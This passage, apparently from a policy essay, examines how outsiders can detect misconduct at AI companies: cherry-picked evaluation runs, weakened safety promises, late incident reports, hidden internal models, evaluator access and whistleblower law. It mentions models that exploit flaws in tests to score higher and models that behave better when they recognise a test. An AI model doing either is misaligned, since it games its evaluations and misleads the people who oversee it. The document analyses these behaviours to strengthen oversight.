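An evaluator who can rerun a test on the same model can easily expose a false result, but a misleading result is harder to expose because honest testers can get very different results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours when METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. In a UK AI Security Institute evaluation,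 letting a model process ten times as much text improved its performance by up to 59%.

A company that wants a reassuring number can choose a test set-up that produces one. It can also run a test repeatedly and publish only the best run. If a model crosses a danger threshold in 60% of runs, it has a 92% chance of staying below the threshold at least once in five runs. The published figure would be genuine, so an evaluator would need the list of all five runs to detect the deception.

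Under California's SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large AI developer that does not follow its own published safety framework. A promise to test every new model before staff use it is easy to check against dated records, but a promise to act when AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of research leaves room for disputes like the one over METR's findings about Anthropic. A company can also weaken a promise before it becomes inconvenient, in which case an outsider who compares the two versions will find a change of policy but no breach.

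Weak security counts as misconduct only if it breaks a law or a commitment. Outsiders can test a company's security by trying to break in, as specialists hired by banks and software companies already do. But a failed attempt shows only that these specialists couldn't get in during the test, and if they do get in, their findings may be too dangerous to publish until the company has fixed the fault.

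Late reporting is easier to prove than most misconduct, provided someone learns of the incident. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. An investigator can compare the date of the report with the date of the first internal alert. However, the law covers only certain serious events, and the company is the first to judge whether an event qualifies. If it wrongly decides that one doesn't and no victim complains, outsiders may never learn that a report was due.

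Companies routinely keep new models to themselves for a while, which breaks no rule unless they have promised or are required to disclose them. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An outsider with records of a company's computing use could check for omissions by comparing the total with the amount used by the declared models. If the company's chips did 100 units of work and the declared models account for 85, it should be able to explain the other 15. A small secret project that used one unit would go unnoticed among ordinary experiments. Without these records, an evaluator could make the same mistake as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq, who checked the declared sites correctly but missed undeclared work.

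Selective evidence is harder to detect because the evaluator has to notice what is missing. FTI noticed that a document was missing at X only because the company had mentioned it. An evaluator can protect herself by choosing which records to read from a complete index, but she depends on someone at the company to compile it.

Pressure on staff resembles the factory manager's threat to a union member. A manager who says that a safety assessment "needs to be finished by Friday" may be setting an ordinary deadline or telling the team what to conclude. An early draft with a more negative conclusion would help outsiders tell which, and so would private interviews with several people who were present. One interview would probably not be enough, because the manager can offer an innocent explanation.

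Company leaders could secretly use an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, perhaps to gain an advantage over business rivals or regulators. The company's computers would probably record this at first, but a chief executive may be able to decide who can read the records, how long they are kept and whether an evaluator comes at all. If the company has no written rule on how its leaders may use models, there may also be no clear standard to judge them by. The argument from other fields implies that outsiders are least likely to detect this kind of misconduct, because the suspects may control the records, the standard and the scope of any evaluation.

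### Deeper access and its risks

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety unless evaluators can rule this out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the institute where Brundage works, argues that evaluators therefore need more than a model's answers. It recommends giving them the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model further and access to its internal workings. It also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the company's own testers used, unless the company can show they don't need it.

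Evaluators have a professional interest in more access, but their request for equal access is reasonable. If a company needs to look inside a model to trust its own test result, an outsider who cannot look inside has less reason to trust it.

AI companies defend limits on outsiders' access mainly on security grounds. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, to protect training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and a detailed description of the safeguards could help someone defeat them. The Forum adds that assessors must show they can keep information confidential before receiving it, and that few people have the right expertise.

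These are good reasons to control how evaluators work, but weaker reasons to keep them out. Apollo Research suggests running sensitive tests in isolated environments, and an evaluator can examine a model on the company's premises without taking a copy. If hundreds of employees already have access, giving it to a few more people adds little risk, though the company has less control over outsiders. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to models' reasoning since GPT-5.

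An evaluator needs emails, meeting notes and logs to detect most of the misconduct in the table, and access to a model would help little. Security is a weaker reason to withhold these records than to withhold access to a model, since a thief could not use the minutes of a safety meeting to run one. Companies may still fear lawsuits and embarrassment. The Forum itself acknowledges that documents show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

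### What protected staff can add

Employees can report misconduct that leaves no record and tell investigators which records to request. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, released internal documents showing that the company's systems promoted divisive and harmful content, as Solarova and colleagues recount. In 2024 Facebook's official auditor gave no opinion on how its algorithms worked.

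The law protects some of the people who might report misconduct at an AI company. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, even if the catastrophic danger they report breaks no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Officers and directors receive regular summaries of these reports, but the company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

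An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on other laws for protection. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the authorities or a manager about a suspected breach of state or federal law, but not those who report a broken promise that the company had no legal duty to keep. SB 53 made published safety frameworks legally binding, so the general law now covers reports of more broken promises. Federal law protects people who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission and pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. That could cover an engineer who reports that a company lied to investors about its safety tests.

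The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and both current and former employees. If a company dismisses someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. This would help in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of the three researchers, where outsiders could not tell the reason.

Legal protection for whistleblowers works best when many people know about the misconduct. A company may never learn which of 200 employees reported a false test result, but it can more easily identify who made an anonymous report if only four people heard the chief executive order someone to delete a log. If that employee faces retaliation, winning a court case three years later may not restore her career. Rewards, and rules that require the employer to prove it did not retaliate, offset some of that risk. Staff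 are still most likely to report a clear breach that they can document, which an outside evaluator might also find with enough time and access.
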